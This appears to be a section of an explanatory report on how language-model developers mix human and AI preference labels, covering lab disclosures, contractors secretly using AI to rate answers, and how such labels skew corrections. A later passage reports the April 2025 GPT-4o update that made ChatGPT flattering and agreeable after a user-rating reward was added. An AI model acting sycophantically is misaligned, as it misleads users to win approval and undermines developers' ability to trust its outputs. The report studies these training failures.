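This is a difficult case for the correction methods in earlier sections. Qwen3-32B's answers are usually better than Qwen3-0.6B's, so people would probably agree with most of the labels. A double-labelled sample would then show few disagreements, and a correction based on them would change almost nothing. Developers can detect the fault by testing the trained model and reduce it by using a wider range of teachers. Training on the AI-judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase.

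### What the largest laboratories disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish much less about their preference data. When Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to generate synthetic data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. These rankings continue the approach of Constitutional AI. Anthropic didn't say how many rankings it uses or how many human labels it combines with them.

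Anthropic has confirmed that it also has people review real conversations, and it limits this to users who have agreed to help improve its models, according to *OpenAI angajează contractori pentru a citi conversațiile reale ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT*, Point.md's Romanian-language summary of reporting by the news site 404 Media.

OpenAI's 2025 documentation for GPT-5 mentions data from users, human trainers and researchers. Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 3 Pro lists human preference data among the model's training data. Neither gives amounts. Lambert wrote in 2026 that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models was still unknown.

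Published accounts are a biased sample of what developers do. A developer that used only public models and datasets can publish everything, while one that spent millions on private human labels has a commercial reason not to. Public reports may therefore make human labels look less common than they are.

### Why laboratories still pay for human labels

Lambert observes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, while leading laboratories treat human data as a competitive advantage. One possible reason is that many academic experiments train a small model on labels from a much stronger one, and a laboratory building the strongest model has no stronger model to provide labels. This can't be the full explanation, because in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* a model improved using scores from a judge no stronger than itself.

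Another possible explanation is that academic studies compare AI labels with poor human ones. Many use old public datasets such as Anthropic's dialogues, where people often disagree about which answer is better. A laboratory can pay for labels on its current model's answers, give detailed instructions and discard bad batches. The Skywork experiment supports this explanation, since the gain from human labelling grew from 0.4 to 3.2 points as annotators got better information and tools.

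Developers may need some human labels, but not many. NVIDIA and Skywork both used small human datasets to guide the labelling of much larger synthetic ones. Replacing half of a large human dataset with AI labels may do no measurable harm, while removing the last few thousand human labels could do much more damage.

Human labels may also give developers finer control over qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as a model's personality. Lambert mentions this as a hypothesis that nobody has studied. Laboratories may instead value human data mainly because it is private, whereas any competitor can use the same commercial AI judge. To separate these last two explanations, a laboratory would need to train the same model with and without its human labels and have people compare the results. Skywork's ablations come closest to this experiment, but they compare reward models on benchmarks and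 don't test policies trained with those models.

### Human raters who use AI

Human labels can correct an AI judge only if people supply them. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by 404 Media, that contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors, two of whom said people had been dismissed for this. One admitted to using AI and shared what they said was a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

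The rules bar people who review contractors' work from using AI themselves, including Grammarly and AI translation. They also ban AI-detection software as unreliable, so reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell contractors what made them suspicious. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits the use of language models and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

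Nobody knows how common the practice is. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time", and an internal document says projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, but neither gives a rate. Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman also told the *Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had used AI to rate AI outputs. A count of dismissed contractors would include only those who were caught.

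A 2023 study by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of crowdworkers used a language model when asked to summarise text. The study covered only a few dozen people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and writing a summary is a different task from choosing between two answers. The estimate shows that the problem can be large, but it can't be applied to OpenAI's contractors.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. These habits affect a correction differently than secretly using AI does. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, people pick it in 55 per cent, and the two disagree on 25 per cent of pairs. The table shows the average effect if a fifth of the human labels are not honest choices.

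| What a fifth of the human labels are | Corrected estimate for the longer answer | Apparent disagreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest choices, like the rest | 55% | 25% |
| Random choices | 54% | 30% |
| Deliberately wrong choices | 53% | 35% |
| Verdicts copied from the AI judge | 58% | 20% |

Random and deliberately wrong labels make the judge look worse than it is. Copied labels always agree with the judge, so they make it look better than it is and leave a fifth of its bias uncorrected. Collecting more labels from the same workforce wouldn't help. A developer who checked contractors by comparing their labels with the judge's would also give the best marks to those who copied.

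The contractors might use a different model from the developer's judge, but this would reduce the problem only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Several studies have found that AI judges share many of their errors. If the developer supervised some of the labelling, it would have a cleaner sample to compare with the rest.

Skywork's annotators also used AI, but openly and under rules that made them responsible for the final choice. This seems to have improved their labels on questions with checkable answers, but on questions of taste it could bias them towards the model's preferences, which the human labels are supposed to correct.

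### User ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

Honest human labels can also lead training in the wrong direction. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

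A new reward signal can have a large effect even at a modest weight. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a plain one on the main signal but 1 point higher on user ratings. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results:

| Weight on user ratings | Flattering answer's lead in total reward | Flattering answers after training |
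|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 27% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 73% |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. It also said that several changes may have contributed, including one to how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI therefore identified the ratings as a likely cause but didn't report the size of their effect.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial couldn't show whether the testers were right, because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

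Using these ratings as the truth in a correction would have made the problem worse. If an AI judge had preferred the plain answers where users did not, the correction would have removed that preference as bias. With millions of ratings, the margin of error would have been tiny even if users' approval was the wrong target.

One response is to have someone other than the user judge the answer. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Cox reports that OpenAI now pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, which includes checking for sycophancy. An outside reader has less reason to reward flattery aimed at the user, but also knows less about whether the answer helped them.
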